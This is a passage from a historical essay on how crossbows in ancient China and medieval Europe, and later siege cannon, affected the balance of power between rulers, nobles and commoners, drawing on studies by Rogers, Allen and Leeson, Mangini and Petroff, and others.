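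The most famous early use of the crossbow was at Maling in 341 BC, when the eastern state of Qi ambushed an army from Wei, then one of the strongest states. The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BC, says that the Qi strategist Sun Bin told his men to light fewer cooking fires each day, so that the Wei general, Pang Juan, would think they were deserting. Pang Juan left his infantry behind and hurried after them with his fastest troops. At dusk he reached a narrow road where Sun Bin had hidden ten thousand crossbowmen, with orders to shoot when they saw a light. Sun Bin had written on a tree there that Pang Juan would die beneath it. When Pang Juan lit a torch to read the message, the crossbowmen shot together. His army broke, and he killed himself.

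Sima Qian lived more than two centuries after the battle, and the message on the tree sounds like a storyteller's addition. "Ten thousand" in Chinese can also mean a great many. But the ambush would have suited crossbows, because crossbowmen could lie in wait with their strings drawn, and conscripts did not need to be good shots to hit men crowded on a road. Wei lost its crown prince and never regained its leading position.

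### Ranks and registers in Qin

Qin, a state on the western edge of the Chinese world, attacked Wei the following year and eventually conquered all its rivals. In the 350s BC, its minister Shang Yang had begun to make social rank depend on success in war. According to *The Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of writings from his school, a soldier who took the head of an armoured enemy rose one rank and received land, a house plot and a servant. There were eventually about twenty ranks, and men who held them also got lighter punishments for some crimes. Sima Qian adds that members of the ruling family without military merit lost their place on the family's register. Noble birth no longer guaranteed status, and a commoner could earn some, but only by serving the ruler.

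Officials also needed to know whom to call up. In 375 BC Qin began registering households in groups of five. Under Shang Yang, members of each group had to report one another's crimes or share the punishment. From 231 BC, men had to register their ages.

Archaeologists have found documents that confirm parts of this system. The tomb of a local official at Shuihudi, from about 217 BC, contained legal texts on bamboo strips, including a model case in which two soldiers claimed the same severed head. At Liye in southern China, excavators found household registers that list the head of each family with his rank, followed by his wife, his children and any slaves.

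The registers allowed Qin to mobilise huge numbers of men. In 260 BC, while fighting the state of Zhao at Changping, the king of Qin gave the people of one region an extra rank each and then sent all its males aged fifteen or over to the front. Sima Qian claims that Zhao lost more than 400,000 men there. Many historians doubt the figure, but even a quarter of it would imply armies far larger than most chariot nobles had led.

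In Andreski's terms, Qin had a high military participation ratio, which according to his theory should have reduced the privileges of the few. The gap between nobles and farmers did narrow in Qin, but the king gained power over both.

Chariots went out of use gradually. Zhao's king began training cavalry in 307 BC, and a century later Qin's army still combined chariots with cavalry, infantry and crossbowmen. By then, however, the men who rode in the chariots held posts in the king's army and no longer brought their own followers.

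### The bronze triggers of the Terracotta Army

The best physical evidence of how Qin armed its soldiers comes from the tomb of the king who became the First Emperor of China in 221 BC. The several thousand life-size clay warriors made to guard it had real bronze weapons. The wooden parts of the crossbows have mostly rotted, but Li and colleagues studied 216 bronze triggers from the eastern end of the largest pit.

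Each trigger has three working parts, which turn on two pins. The tumbler hooks the string and carries a sighting pin. The user pulls a handle below the tumbler, and a rocking lever connects the handle to the tumbler. The mechanism has no spring, so the parts must fit together closely.

To find out how the workshops had organised this work, Li and colleagues measured three dimensions of each part and sorted the parts by size and shape into three groups of handles, four of tumblers and four of levers. The measurements within a group varied very little, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between 0.6% and 6.3%.

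They then looked at which groups occurred together. Of the 216 triggers, 208 belong to just eight of the 48 possible combinations, including 126 that belong to a single one. If one team had cast all the handles, another had cast all the tumblers, and a third had assembled triggers from the mixed stock, the triggers should have been spread across many more combinations. Small teams therefore probably cast and assembled complete triggers, one batch at a time.

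The researchers also mapped the triggers in the pit and compared the pattern with random arrangements. Triggers of the same combination tended to lie close together, as expected if workers had stored each batch together, possibly in an arsenal, and then carried it to the pit. About 70% of the triggers have marks, and a few bear a character that probably refers to a government workshop. Marcos Martinón-Torres and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in the arrowheads. The metal in each bundle of a hundred had its own chemical composition, so a team most likely poured the whole bundle from one crucible.

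The triggers were mass-produced, though probably without fully interchangeable parts, since workers filed the pieces by hand and seem to have marked them to show which belonged together. Someone had to set a common standard for the teams and check that they kept to it. Li and colleagues see the triggers as a small example of Qin's close control over the wider economy.

No one has found the workshops, and craftsmen may have made these triggers specially for the tomb. But the design matches triggers from other Qin sites, and the dated lances and halberds from the pits were made in 244–228 BC, when Qin was still fighting its rivals. The study is good evidence that the state could organise the manufacture of complicated weapons, but it doesn't show how much those weapons contributed to Qin's victories.

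After 221 BC, according to Sima Qian, the First Emperor ordered officials to collect weapons from all over the empire and melt them down for bells and twelve huge statues. The Qin dynasty lasted only about fifteen more years. In 209 BC heavy rain delayed a party of conscripts on their way to garrison duty. They believed the penalty for lateness was death, so they killed their officers and rebelled, and within three years the dynasty had fallen.

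The Han emperors, who came next, kept both conscripts and crossbows. In the 120s BC their chancellor, Gongsun Hong, proposed a ban on private bows and crossbows, arguing that ten bandits with drawn crossbows could hold off a hundred officers. Another official, Wuqiu Shouwang, answered that bandits would ignore the ban and honest people would lose their protection, and the emperor let the proposal drop. Privately owned crossbows evidently gave ordinary people some power, at least against local officials.

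### The Church's ban of 1139

The crossbow became common in western Europe in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, when many lords there had castles and kings had much less control over the population than Qin's rulers had. In April 1139 at least five hundred churchmen met in Rome under Pope Innocent II for the Second Lateran Council. Their decrees, in the English version reprinted in EWTN's *History and Text*, forbade anyone to use "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians, under pain of anathema, a solemn form of excommunication.

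Matthew Strickland's book *War and Chivalry*, in a passage quoted on History Stack Exchange, treats the ban as part of a wider effort to limit violence among Christians. Popular histories sometimes describe it as an attempt to protect knights from a weapon that let peasants kill them, but the council banned the ordinary bow in the same sentence, though people had been using bows for thousands of years. The council was also strict with knights. It banned their tournaments, denied Christian burial to men who died in them, and forbade fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning.

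H. J. Schroeder, whose 1937 translation is in the Medieval Sourcebook, takes the Latin word *ballistarii* to mean "slingers" and thinks the council was referring to a sort of shooting contest for wagers. That seems less likely, because *ballistarii* was a normal term for crossbowmen, and a ban on using their skill against Christians fits war better than sport.

The ban had little effect. Strickland says that commanders ignored it completely, and lists Richard I of England and Philip II of France among those who later used many crossbowmen. Some modern writers claim that Conrad III of Germany obeyed it for thirteen years. When History Stack Exchange users looked for the origin of this claim, they cited only a modern encyclopaedia and a magazine article from 1961.

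### Kings, barons and hired crossbowmen

English kings bought crossbow equipment on a scale that few of their subjects could match. *English government bought many millions of crossbow bolts during thirteenth century* (2013) summarises the historian David Bachrach's study of royal accounts from the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In some years the government made or bought hundreds of thousands of bolts. King John (reigned 1199–1216) paid for workshops to make them and bought more from private suppliers. Edward I's officials later saved money by ordering winches that men could move between weapons and large numbers of the cheapest wooden crossbows.

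John also hired foreign soldiers, whom his barons hated. In clause 51 of Magna Carta, the charter they forced on him in 1215, he promised to send away all foreign knights, crossbowmen and mercenaries as soon as peace returned. The barons objected to these men because they depended on the king for their living and had no reason to side with the barons. Some reference works wrongly say that Magna Carta banned the crossbow itself.

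War resumed within months. When John died, the regents for his young son reissued the charter without this clause. In 1217 they marched to relieve the castle at Lincoln with about 400 knights and 317 crossbowmen. Falkes de Bréauté, a mercenary captain from Normandy, got his crossbowmen into the castle. They were the sort of soldier the barons had tried to expel, and they helped the regents win by shooting down the rebel barons' horses from the walls.

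Falkes grew rich in royal service and held several castles, but he could not keep them without the government's support. After he fell out with it in 1224, a royal army besieged his castle at Bedford and hanged most of the garrison, and Falkes went into exile.

Genoa, a trading city on the Italian coast, became well known for good crossbows and for supplying crossbowmen, as The Medieval Combat Society notes. The king of France hired large numbers of them for his war with England. At Crécy in 1346 they advanced while their big shields were still in the baggage, and English longbowmen outshot them. The Genoese blamed wet bowstrings. Each man reportedly carried only twelve bolts, enough for about five minutes at two or three shots a minute. When they fell back, the French king ordered his knights to cut them down, according to the chronicler Jean Froissart. The Genoese were foreigners with no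 land or allies in France, so he had little to fear from mistreating them.

Crossbowmen had more influence when they were citizens of the town they defended. A wall protected them while they reloaded, and a craftsman could stay in practice without giving up his trade. Flemish towns had respected guilds of crossbowmen, but the historian Laura Crombie notes that these towns also had laws against shooting inside the walls. Military strength in such towns belonged to organised citizens, usually the better-off ones, rather than to everyone who could use a crossbow.

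*The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) describes how many Italian cities later gave up this arrangement, replacing their citizen armies with hired foreigners between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries. A hired commander could become dangerous if he had a large enough army and a weak employer. Francesco Sforza, who had fought both for and against Milan, made himself its duke in 1450, though his strength was mainly in heavy cavalry.

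### The infantry victories of the fourteenth century

Crossbowmen fought beside and against European knights for some two hundred years without ending the knights' dominance in open battle. According to Rogers, knights rode to battle on ordinary horses and changed to their warhorses at the last moment, while foot soldiers with crossbows and long spears protected them with a defensive line. The knights then charged. The infantry could defeat an enemy who attacked their line, but they could rarely win a battle by attacking on their own.

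This began to change after 1300. Flemish townsmen beat a French army at Courtrai in 1302, the Scots beat the English at Bannockburn in 1314, and the Swiss beat the Austrians at Morgarten in 1315. Rogers warns against making too much of these victories. Wet ground trapped the horses at Courtrai and Bannockburn, and at Morgarten the Swiss caught the Austrians in a mountain pass. On better ground, the French defeated the Flemings in 1304 and again in 1328. Rogers gives more weight to Laupen in 1339, where Swiss infantry won in the open against a larger force that included cavalry, and to Crécy, where the English beat an army about three times the size of their own.

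The winners of these battles relied mainly on pikes, halberds and longbows. The best-known crossbowmen of the period, the Genoese at Crécy, were on the losing side. The crossbow therefore contributed only a little to any effect these victories had on the nobility's position.

Rogers finds the clearest political effect in Flanders, where the guilds that had supplied the troops at Courtrai gained power and control of their own finances. In England, the Commons met separately from the Lords for the first time on record in 1341, soon after archers had proved their value in several battles. A man whose land brought in forty shillings a year had to own a bow, and the same income later became the qualification for voting. But Rogers accepts that kings also needed the commons' taxes. That need might have strengthened Parliament even without archers.

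Battles also became far deadlier for nobles. Knights had usually tried to capture one another for ransom, and only three of the roughly 900 who fought at Brémule in 1119 died. Common soldiers were seldom worth a ransom and were less inclined to spare a nobleman. The French lost about a thousand knights at Courtrai and over 1,600 at Agincourt in 1415.

The nobles survived as a class, however. They replaced mail with steel plates, and English and French knights often fought on foot. Most importantly, they still owned the land and commanded the armies, and commoners' weapons did not directly change that.

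### The longbow puzzle

*Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (Allen and Leeson, 2015) argues that the rulers of France and Scotland had a political reason to keep the crossbow after the English victories with the longbow, which the two economists consider the better weapon. Longbows were cheap and easy to make, but a king who wanted good archers had to train large numbers of his subjects. Those men kept their skill when they went home and could easily find another bow, so a rebellious noble could recruit them against the king. Crossbows were harder to make and took little training, so a king could limit how many men he armed and presumably take the weapons back afterwards. On this view, only England was politically stable enough to risk the longbow.

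This turns Quigley's reasoning about training around, because a king who pays for the training may be creating a skill that he cannot confiscate.

Allen and Leeson support the argument by comparing England, France and Scotland, and an example from Rogers also fits it. Charles VI of France, who reigned from 1380 to 1422, gave up a plan to train all his subjects with the bow after realising that common archers, if they gathered, "would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles". Charles feared commoners, whereas Allen and Leeson mainly have ambitious nobles in mind, but their argument would predict his response. English kings had reason for similar fears. Many of the rebels in the Great Revolt of 1381 carried longbows, and although they did not get all they wanted, they did end the poll tax.

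When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), commenters raised several objections. They were not specialists, but some of their points are easy to check. The most serious is that England was not very stable. Its nobles forced out Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399, and fought the Wars of the Roses from 1455. Henry III's government required many ordinary men to own bows in 1252, six years before his barons took control of it. Allen and Leeson's argument requires only that England was more stable than its neighbours, which is defensible. One commenter quoted their description of how French borders advanced and retreated between 1100 and 1450. Those shifting borders are evidence of a weak kingdom, but they do not show that fear of rebellion decided which weapon its kings chose.

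Kings elsewhere also tried to train archers, which is hard to explain if they were avoiding the longbow. In 1424 James I of Scotland ordered boys and men to practise archery from the age of twelve, and in 1458 his son's parliament banned football and golf because they interfered with it. In 1448 Charles VII of France told each parish to provide a man with a bow or crossbow, in return for freedom from tax. Rogers says the French tried many times to produce archers as good as England's and never succeeded.

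He suggests a simpler reason for English superiority. The English had built up a supply of strong archers during decades of war against the Welsh and Scots. Medieval longbows had draw weights of up to 180 pounds, so a French king who began training archers after Crécy would have had to wait years for results, but he could hire Genoese crossbowmen at once.

The crossbow was also the better weapon for some purposes. Being able to aim and wait helps a man defending a wall more than shooting quickly does, and much of the fighting in France took place around towns and castles. Rogers puts an archer's full equipment at £1 6s 8d and a crossbowman's at 15s 4d, but the archer's set included better body armour, so these prices don't show which weapon was cheaper.

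Fear of armed subjects probably influenced rulers at times, as it did Charles VI. But England's head start is a better general explanation for why France and Scotland had fewer good archers, because kings in both countries tried to catch up.

### Why the crossbow helped different people

The crossbow's mechanics differed only in detail between China and Europe, so they cannot explain why the political results were so different. Having crossbows does not explain Qin's success against its neighbours either, since all the major states had them. The state of Han (unrelated to the later dynasty) was reputed to make the strongest ones, yet it was the first of the six remaining rivals that Qin conquered, in 230 BC. Qin's registers and officials probably mattered more, because they allowed it to find, arm and feed very large numbers of farmers.

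A European king in 1200 could not call up soldiers in this way. He had to pay for many of the men he needed, and a city, a bishop or a rival lord could hire from the same market. Kings and large towns gained the most because they had the most money.

Castles made an even larger difference. Qin's rulers had removed most of the nobles who had strongholds from which to defy them, but Europe was full of such lords. The crossbow helped them because a few men behind a wall could reload safely and hold off a much larger force. In 1199, Richard I of England was besieging a minor castle at Châlus, in central France, when a member of its small garrison shot him with a crossbow, and he died of the wound.

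## How did siege cannon move power from lords to kings?

A lord with a strong castle could defy his king by holding out until the king ran out of food, money or patience. Cannon that could break stone walls took away much of this protection, and many historians conclude that they moved power from lords to kings. Cannon certainly shortened many sieges. It is harder to show how much of the kings' growing power came from them, because kings were also gaining new taxes, permanent troops and useful marriages in the same decades.

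### Why castles protected lords

A medieval army could climb a castle's walls, dig under them until they collapsed, throw stones at them with catapults, or wait for the garrison to starve. As McGaha explains in *Cannon and Fortresses in Early Modern Europe*, high walls made climbing dangerous, a moat hindered digging, and stone withstood most catapults, so attackers often had to wait.

A long siege was harder for a large army than for a small garrison. Suppose 30 men hold a castle and each eats a kilogram of grain a day. They need about 11 tonnes for a year, which they can store before the enemy arrives. A besieging army of 3,000 eats that much in less than four days, and has to cart it in or take it from the surrounding farms.

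After Henry III of England defeated his rebellious barons in 1265, some of them held out in Kenilworth Castle. He besieged it for about six months in 1266 with the resources of the whole kingdom. During the siege, his side offered the rebels terms that let them buy back their confiscated lands. In the early 1300s the French lawyer Pierre Dubois, whom Rogers quotes, complained of bargains like this. He wrote that a king could hardly take a castle within a year, and that even a successful siege cost more than the castle was worth, so the stronger side often settled on poor terms.

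A determined king could take almost any single castle, as Henry III did at Bedford in 1224, but lords knew he couldn't do this to dozens of them in one year.

### From bombards to guns on wheels

The first European guns were cheap, but they did not threaten castles. In 1353 a gun that probably weighed about forty pounds cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald (a frame-mounted engine that shot large bolts). Besiegers mostly fired such guns over the walls at houses. When the English attacked Berwick in 1333 with guns and catapults, they destroyed many buildings but still had to starve the town.

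Gunsmiths then made much larger guns, called bombards. According to Rogers, a French gun of 1375 fired a stone ball of about 100 pounds, and two that the duke of Burgundy bought in 1409 fired balls of 700 to 950 pounds. The Pumhart von Steyr, an Austrian gun of about 1420, fired a stone ball 80 centimetres across that weighed over 1,500 pounds.

Size alone was not enough, and Rogers gives more weight to several improvements between 1400 and 1430. The most important was a longer barrel. In 1400 the barrel of a large bombard was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 it was at least three times as long, so the burning powder pushed the ball for longer and it came out faster. This made a large difference because a ball's energy depends on the square of its speed:

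energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A ball that travels half as fast again carries 2.25 times the energy.

Longer barrels also made cannon faster to load. Crews with the older bombards wedged the ball in and sealed it with wet mud and straw, which had to dry before they could fire. One gunner who managed three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought only the devil could have helped him. With longer barrels, crews could tolerate some leaking gas and leave out the mud.

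Gunpowder also improved when makers began mixing the ingredients wet, then drying them into grains, a process called corning. Flame spreads quickly through the gaps between grains, so the charge burns faster. Some gunners of the time claimed that corned powder was three times as strong, while McGaha puts the gain at 30%. Ironworkers also learned to waste less metal in smelting, and the price of cannon for a given weight fell by about a third.

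According to McNeill's *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800*, by about 1430 the largest bombards were 12 to 15 feet long and fired balls up to about 30 inches wide. They could break castle walls, but they were so hard to move that craftsmen sometimes cast them at the siege itself. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) mentions an Ottoman bombard of 1464 that weighed nearly 17 tonnes.

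French and Burgundian gunmakers solved this problem between 1465 and 1477, during an arms race between their rulers, by replacing stone balls with smaller iron ones. Stone balls often shattered against a wall, whereas iron balls stayed whole and struck a smaller area. A 9-inch iron ball weighs about 100 pounds, while a 30-inch stone ball weighs roughly 1,300. The gun could therefore be only 6 to 8 feet long, though it needed a thicker barrel. Church bell founders cast many of these guns in bronze, which cost three times as much as iron but was less likely to burst. Horses could pull such a gun on a wheeled carriage wherever a heavy wagon could go, and its crew could ready it to fire within minutes of arriving.

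### The French campaigns of 1449 to 1453

The French king Charles VII drove the English out of Normandy before these mobile guns existed, and Rogers bases much of his argument on how quickly Charles did it. Rogers dates the start of what he calls the "Artillery Revolution" to the 1420s and 1430s, when gunpowder ended the long advantage of defenders in sieges.

His evidence comes largely from chroniclers, who usually recorded why a garrison had surrendered. In the sieges of the 1410s and early 1420s, the reason was nearly always hunger. From about the mid-1420s, they began to say that guns had made a place impossible to defend. The English were among the first to benefit. At Sainte-Suzanne, in north-western France, the earl of Salisbury set up nine large bombards and many smaller guns, and knocked down the walls by firing day and night. In 1430 the Burgundians forced the castle of Choisy to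 surrender within a few days.

Rogers also gives the lengths of many sieges in France, including these:

| Place and year | Attackers | Length of siege |
|---|---|---|
| Rouen, 1418–19 | English | Nearly 6 months |
| Cherbourg, 1418 | English | 7 months |
| Melun, 1420 | English | 18 weeks |
| Guise, 1424–25 | English | Over a year |
| Harfleur, 1440 | English | Over 3 months |
| Harfleur, 1449 | French | 17 days of bombardment |
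| Bayeux, 1450 | French | 16 days |
| Blaye, 1451 | French | Walls down in many places after 5 days |

Sieges did become shorter, but by less than the most striking pairs in the table imply. The two sieges of Harfleur seem the best comparison, since the town was the same, but Rogers admits that the English had a fairly weak set of siege guns in 1440. Henry V had taken the town in about five weeks in 1415, when his guns did more damage to houses than to walls.

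A chronicler described how the French attacked Dax, in south-western France. Labourers dug trenches at night and raised banks of earth and wickerwork to shelter the gunners, so the large guns were ready to fire at dawn. These guns battered the walls day and night until they made a breach, and then crews used smaller guns to shoot the men who tried to repair it. Jean and Gaspard Bureau, the brothers who ran the French artillery, became famous for sieges of this kind. However, an account of Harfleur written in 1416–17 describes much the same method, so Rogers concludes that better guns and powder, rather than a new method, made sieges more effective.

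The French invaded Normandy in the summer of 1449 and held all of it by August 1450. An English list from the time names a hundred strongholds lost in 1450. Gascony, in the south-west, fell in 1451 even though many of its people preferred English rule. The next year Bordeaux let an English army back in, but French guns destroyed that army at Castillon in July 1453 and the city surrendered in October.

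The French had much more than guns in their favour. The English government was nearly bankrupt, its garrisons were small and badly paid, and the citizens of Rouen rose against their English garrison and opened the gates to the French. The army that England sent to save Normandy lost in open battle at Formigny in April 1450. A garrison that expects no rescue has little reason to hold out, however thick its walls. Still, cannon did bring down the walls at Bayeux and Blaye in days, and garrisons elsewhere would have heard about it.

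Normandy also went from one king to another, so its fall is poor evidence that lords lost power. Brittany is a better test, because its duke was in principle a vassal of the French king but governed almost independently. In 1487 a French army bombarded the duke's city of Nantes for about six weeks and had to give up. In July 1488 French guns forced Fougères, one of the duke's strongest border fortresses, to surrender in about a week, and the duke's army lost a battle a few days later. The duke soon died, and in 1491 his daughter and heir, Anne, married the French king, Charles VIII.

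In Spain, Ferdinand and Isabella had about 180 siege guns when they conquered the Muslim kingdom of Granada between 1482 and 1492. Rogers cites this as another success for artillery, since Granada's fortresses had resisted Christian kings for centuries. Ronda fell in about two weeks in 1485. But Málaga held out for more than three months in 1487, and Baza for about six months in 1489, so large guns did not always bring a quick victory.

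### Charles VIII's march through Italy

Charles VIII invaded Italy in 1494 to claim the kingdom of Naples. According to McGaha, he had 18,000 men and forty siege guns. Most Italian states let him pass. When a fortress resisted, French guns did in hours what had usually taken Italians days, according to an observer quoted by Rogers.

The best-known example is Monte San Giovanni, a castle on the border of the kingdom of Naples. By the usual account, it had once withstood a seven-year siege, and the French broke in after about eight hours. The seven years may well be an exaggeration. Not every fortress fell so quickly, and the royal castles in the city of Naples held out for some weeks after Charles entered it.

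The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini, who was a boy when the French invaded, later wrote that sieges had once been so slow that a ruler could hardly lose his state. After the invasion, "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it." A weaker ruler could no longer wait behind his walls, so he had to risk a battle. Rogers thinks this gave large states a second advantage, because only they could afford permanent armies good enough to win one.

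Charles lost Naples after his neighbours formed an alliance against him. His garrisons there had surrendered by the end of 1496. Siege guns had helped him take the kingdom in six months, but he lacked the money, troops and allies to hold it.

### Why a fixed cost favours the larger treasury

As early as 1442, the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and similar equipment. This suited a king better than a lord. Suppose an artillery train (the guns with their powder, carts, horses and crews) costs 20,000 a year, and a lord has a yearly revenue of 1,000 while the king has 100,000. The king could maintain the train with a fifth of his revenue, but it would cost 20 times the lord's entire revenue.

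share of revenue = cost of the train / annual revenue

If a siege train costs 20% of the king's revenue but 2,000% of a lord's, only the king can buy one. At a tenth of the price, it would cost the king 2% of his revenue and the lord 200% of his, so the lord still couldn't afford it.

The king can also use the same siege train against one lord after another. Suppose the fighting season lasts 30 weeks. If a siege takes the whole season, he can take one castle a year. If it takes two weeks, plus a week to move the guns, he can take ten. If he also keeps the revenue of each lord he defeats, his annual revenue is 10,000 higher after one season and 20,000 higher after two, which pays for the train.

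Rogers describes a cycle like this in France and Spain. Guns helped a government control outlying regions, the regions paid taxes, and the taxes bought more guns and soldiers. He cites an estimate that western European governments' tax revenue per person, adjusted for inflation, doubled between 1450 and 1500. That fits the cycle, but it would also fit if governments first became better at collecting taxes and then spent some of the money on guns.

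The example assumes that nobody can buy part of a siege train. In practice, a lord could buy one good gun and mount it on his own wall, or he could share the cost of a train with other lords. A hundred lords with revenues of 1,000 each have as much revenue together as the king, and they could buy a train for 200 each. But each lord would prefer to let the other ninety-nine pay, since the train would make him safer whether or not he contributed.

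### Could towns and lords have shared the cost?

Mangini and Petroff argue that the temptation to let others pay for defence, known as free-riding, helps explain why independent cities became part of larger states. Once cannon could break ordinary walls, cities needed low, earth-backed fortresses designed to resist gunfire, and few could afford them.

A group of cities could save money by fortifying only those on the edge of its territory. But the cities in the middle would then be safe without new walls, so they had a reason not to contribute, and the cities on the edge might build only enough to protect themselves. A rich city in the middle might spend its money on its own walls, which would do little to protect the others. A state could tax all the cities and build where the danger was greatest.

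Alliances of cities did have these problems. In the fourteenth century the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns in northern Europe, won territory from Denmark and later gave it back, because its members couldn't agree on who should pay to defend it. In the Netherlands, Delft stopped its neighbour The Hague from building walls. When the Spanish threatened, Delft suggested burning The Hague down to stop them using it.

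To test the theory, the two political scientists used a map of 6,378 fortified cities in central Europe and nearby parts of France and eastern Europe. The map shows what kind of defences each city built and roughly when. They combined it with maps of state borders at five-year intervals.

The researchers first divided each city's distance from the nearest border by its distance from the centre of its state. This ratio was about 64% lower for cities that built walls after 1450 than for those that built earlier, so the later builders were much closer to borders relative to the centre, as the theory predicts. However, they used the lowest ratio each city reached during a whole period, and borders moved more after 1450, which gave every city more chances to be near one.

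They next divided the map into squares and measured how much border disappeared in each, as a sign that states were absorbing their neighbours. The average loss per square rose from 49 km in 1190–1450 to 87 km in 1450–1790. Because the second period is 80 years longer, the loss per century rose by only about a third. Squares that ever had a cannon-resistant fortress lost more border than the others, but only after 1600.

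That is about 150 years after Charles VII's guns broke the walls of Bayeux. Mangini and Petroff suggest that cities gave up their independence only when they faced a serious threat, as nearly all of them did in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Armies had grown enormously by then, so it is hard to give siege guns most of the credit. The walls may also have been built after the conquests. The researchers note that in France, Louis XIV's engineer Vauban fortified towns along a border that the king's armies had already pushed outwards.

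The third test concerns limestone, which builders needed for blocks and mortar. Before 1450, cities close to limestone were slightly more likely to build stone walls. With other factors held constant, a city ten times further away was only about one percentage point less likely to build them. After 1450 the connection disappeared, perhaps because states paid to carry stone where it was needed.

The map leaves out Britain, western France and most of Italy, so it does not cover Normandy, Brittany or Charles VIII's route to Naples. Mangini and Petroff also address Scott Abramson's finding that large European states were more likely to be conquered than small ones. They reply that the richest cities could pay for their own fortresses, while some large states were too loosely governed to defend their borders. Their paper is unpublished, and Petroff's research page, *Historical Political Economy*,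 still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

### Surrendering before the guns fired

A king with good siege guns might not need to fire them. In 1464 an army loyal to Edward IV surrounded rebels in Bamburgh Castle, on the coast of northern England. Its leaders displayed their guns and warned the garrison that they would behead its commander for the first shot that damaged the wall, and another man for every shot after that. The rebels refused to surrender at first. The guns then knocked pieces of the wall into the sea, and the castle soon fell.

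Tchaouchev (2025), in *Learning When to Fight*, tested whether such threats became more convincing once people knew what cannon could do. He argues that a new weapon can cause fighting when the two sides disagree about how good it is. An attacker may think his guns will break the wall in a week, while the defender expects them to fail. When both have seen or heard of the weapon in use, they are more likely to agree on who would win, and the weaker side can give in before any fighting.

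Opinions of cannon varied widely. Christine de Pizan, who wrote a book on warfare in about 1410, thought an attacker needed 248 guns to take a stronghold, roughly as many as the whole French kingdom had in the 1450s. In 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II used heavy guns to break the walls of Constantinople. News of this took months or years to cross Europe.

Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463. He counted them by diocese, the area governed by a bishop, and estimated the cheapest cost of travelling to each one from Constantinople. Dioceses with lower costs should have received detailed reports sooner. In its basic form, his model is:

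expected sieges = exp(*α* × travel cost × after 1453 + diocese + year)

"After 1453" equals 1 in the later years and 0 in the earlier ones. As in Fitzsimmons's study of iron, the diocese terms remove lasting local differences and the year terms remove Europe-wide changes. A positive *α* means that sieges in distant dioceses rose relative to those in nearer ones after 1453.

With further controls, he estimated that a diocese one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had 94% fewer sieges, or about one fewer, in the five years after 1453. Over ten years the reduction was 80%, and the estimate was less statistically certain. The effect should fade if everyone eventually heard the news. But the estimates use only dioceses that had at least one siege in the years studied (73 in the shorter period), so they do not describe Europe as a whole.

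The pattern may have other causes. Tchaouchev acknowledges that sieges in near and distant dioceses may already have been moving in opposite directions before 1453, although his year-by-year test found little sign of this. The Peace of Lodi ended a long war between Milan and Venice in 1454, and civil war broke out in England in 1455. Because Italy is near Constantinople and England is far from it, these two events alone would produce some of the pattern. Tchaouchev partly deals with this by comparing dioceses within the same state in the same year. His result is plausible, but it is based on few places and a short, unusually eventful period.

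If he is right, a count of sieges can't measure how much power cannon gave to kings, because a lord who surrendered at the sight of the guns would not have been besieged.

### Who controlled the gunpowder?

Guns needed gunpowder, and its scarcest ingredient was saltpetre, or potassium nitrate. In Europe, workers extracted saltpetre from soil containing rotting manure and urine, such as stable floors, or scraped it from damp walls. A ruler who controlled the supply could in principle limit everyone else's use of guns.

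Ansani (2025), in *Strategic materials and state capacity in Renaissance Italy*, studied how the popes obtained it. Demand in Rome rose sharply during the fifteenth century, and papal officials responded by combining state control with private business. Ansani sees this as an early example of how buying military supplies helped governments learn to organise and regulate.

The papal government's experience suggests that guns strengthened rulers partly because using many of them required an administration. A lord could buy a cannon, but a government with officials and regular suppliers could keep many firing. However, the popes relied on private merchants for saltpetre, and merchants can usually find other customers. Rulers in that position would have found it difficult to keep saltpetre from a rich town or a great noble.

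### Guns in other hands

DeVries, a historian of medieval weapons, is the best-known critic of the idea that cannon built strong monarchies. In *Early modern military technology*, he wrote that almost everyone agrees that gunpowder shaped all aspects of warfare in the period, from fortress design to the rise of national armies. He challenged the political part of that view in *Gunpowder Weaponry and the Rise of the Early Modern State* (1998), arguing that towns and nobles, as well as kings, owned guns, and that power became more centralised for other reasons.

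He is clearly right about ownership. *Towns and Defence in Later Medieval Germany* reports that even small German towns had many cannon by the early fifteenth century and could make more. Mangini and Petroff's sources list 422 gunmakers in 129 European cities, though many of them worked in later centuries. The finest guns of the 1460s came from the lands of the duke of Burgundy, whom McNeill calls an over-mighty subject of the French king.

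Other lords had guns too. In 1465 a league of French princes, including the duke's heir, rebelled against Louis XI with artillery of their own, and Louis had to give Normandy to his brother to end the war. He took it back within months, after the princes quarrelled.

Good evidence also supports DeVries's other claim. In 1439 Charles VII forbade French lords to raise troops without his permission, and he was soon collecting the main direct tax without seeking regular consent. He put down a revolt by some of his nobles in 1440 and created permanent companies of cavalry in 1445. He did all of this before he used his guns to recover Normandy. Later kings gained a great deal of territory through inheritance and marriage as well as war. Louis XI inherited Provence in 1481, Charles VIII's marriage secured Brittany, and the union of Spain began with the marriage of Ferdinand and Isabella in 1469.

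These facts rule out a royal monopoly of guns in western Europe and make it unlikely that cannon started the growth of royal power. They are weaker evidence against Rogers's point about scale. A town might defend itself well with twenty guns yet be unable to haul a train of siege guns across a province all summer, and few lords could do that either. Cannon were probably most useful to kings who already had reliable taxes, because those kings could now defeat several stubborn lords in the time one siege used to take.

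Where the king was weak, cannon shifted power to others. The German emperor had no large tax revenue or permanent army, and regional princes often gained instead. In 1414 Frederick of Hohenzollern, the new ruler of Brandenburg, used a borrowed bombard to break the castles of the Quitzows, a noble family that had defied him. A century later Franz von Sickingen, a knight rich enough to have his own artillery, attacked the archbishop of Trier but failed to take his city. In the spring of 1523 the archbishop and two other princes brought their guns to Sickingen's castle at Landstuhl. He had expected to hold out for months, but the walls gave way within days, and he died of his wounds just after surrendering.

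## Why did cannon unite large empires elsewhere but not western Europe?

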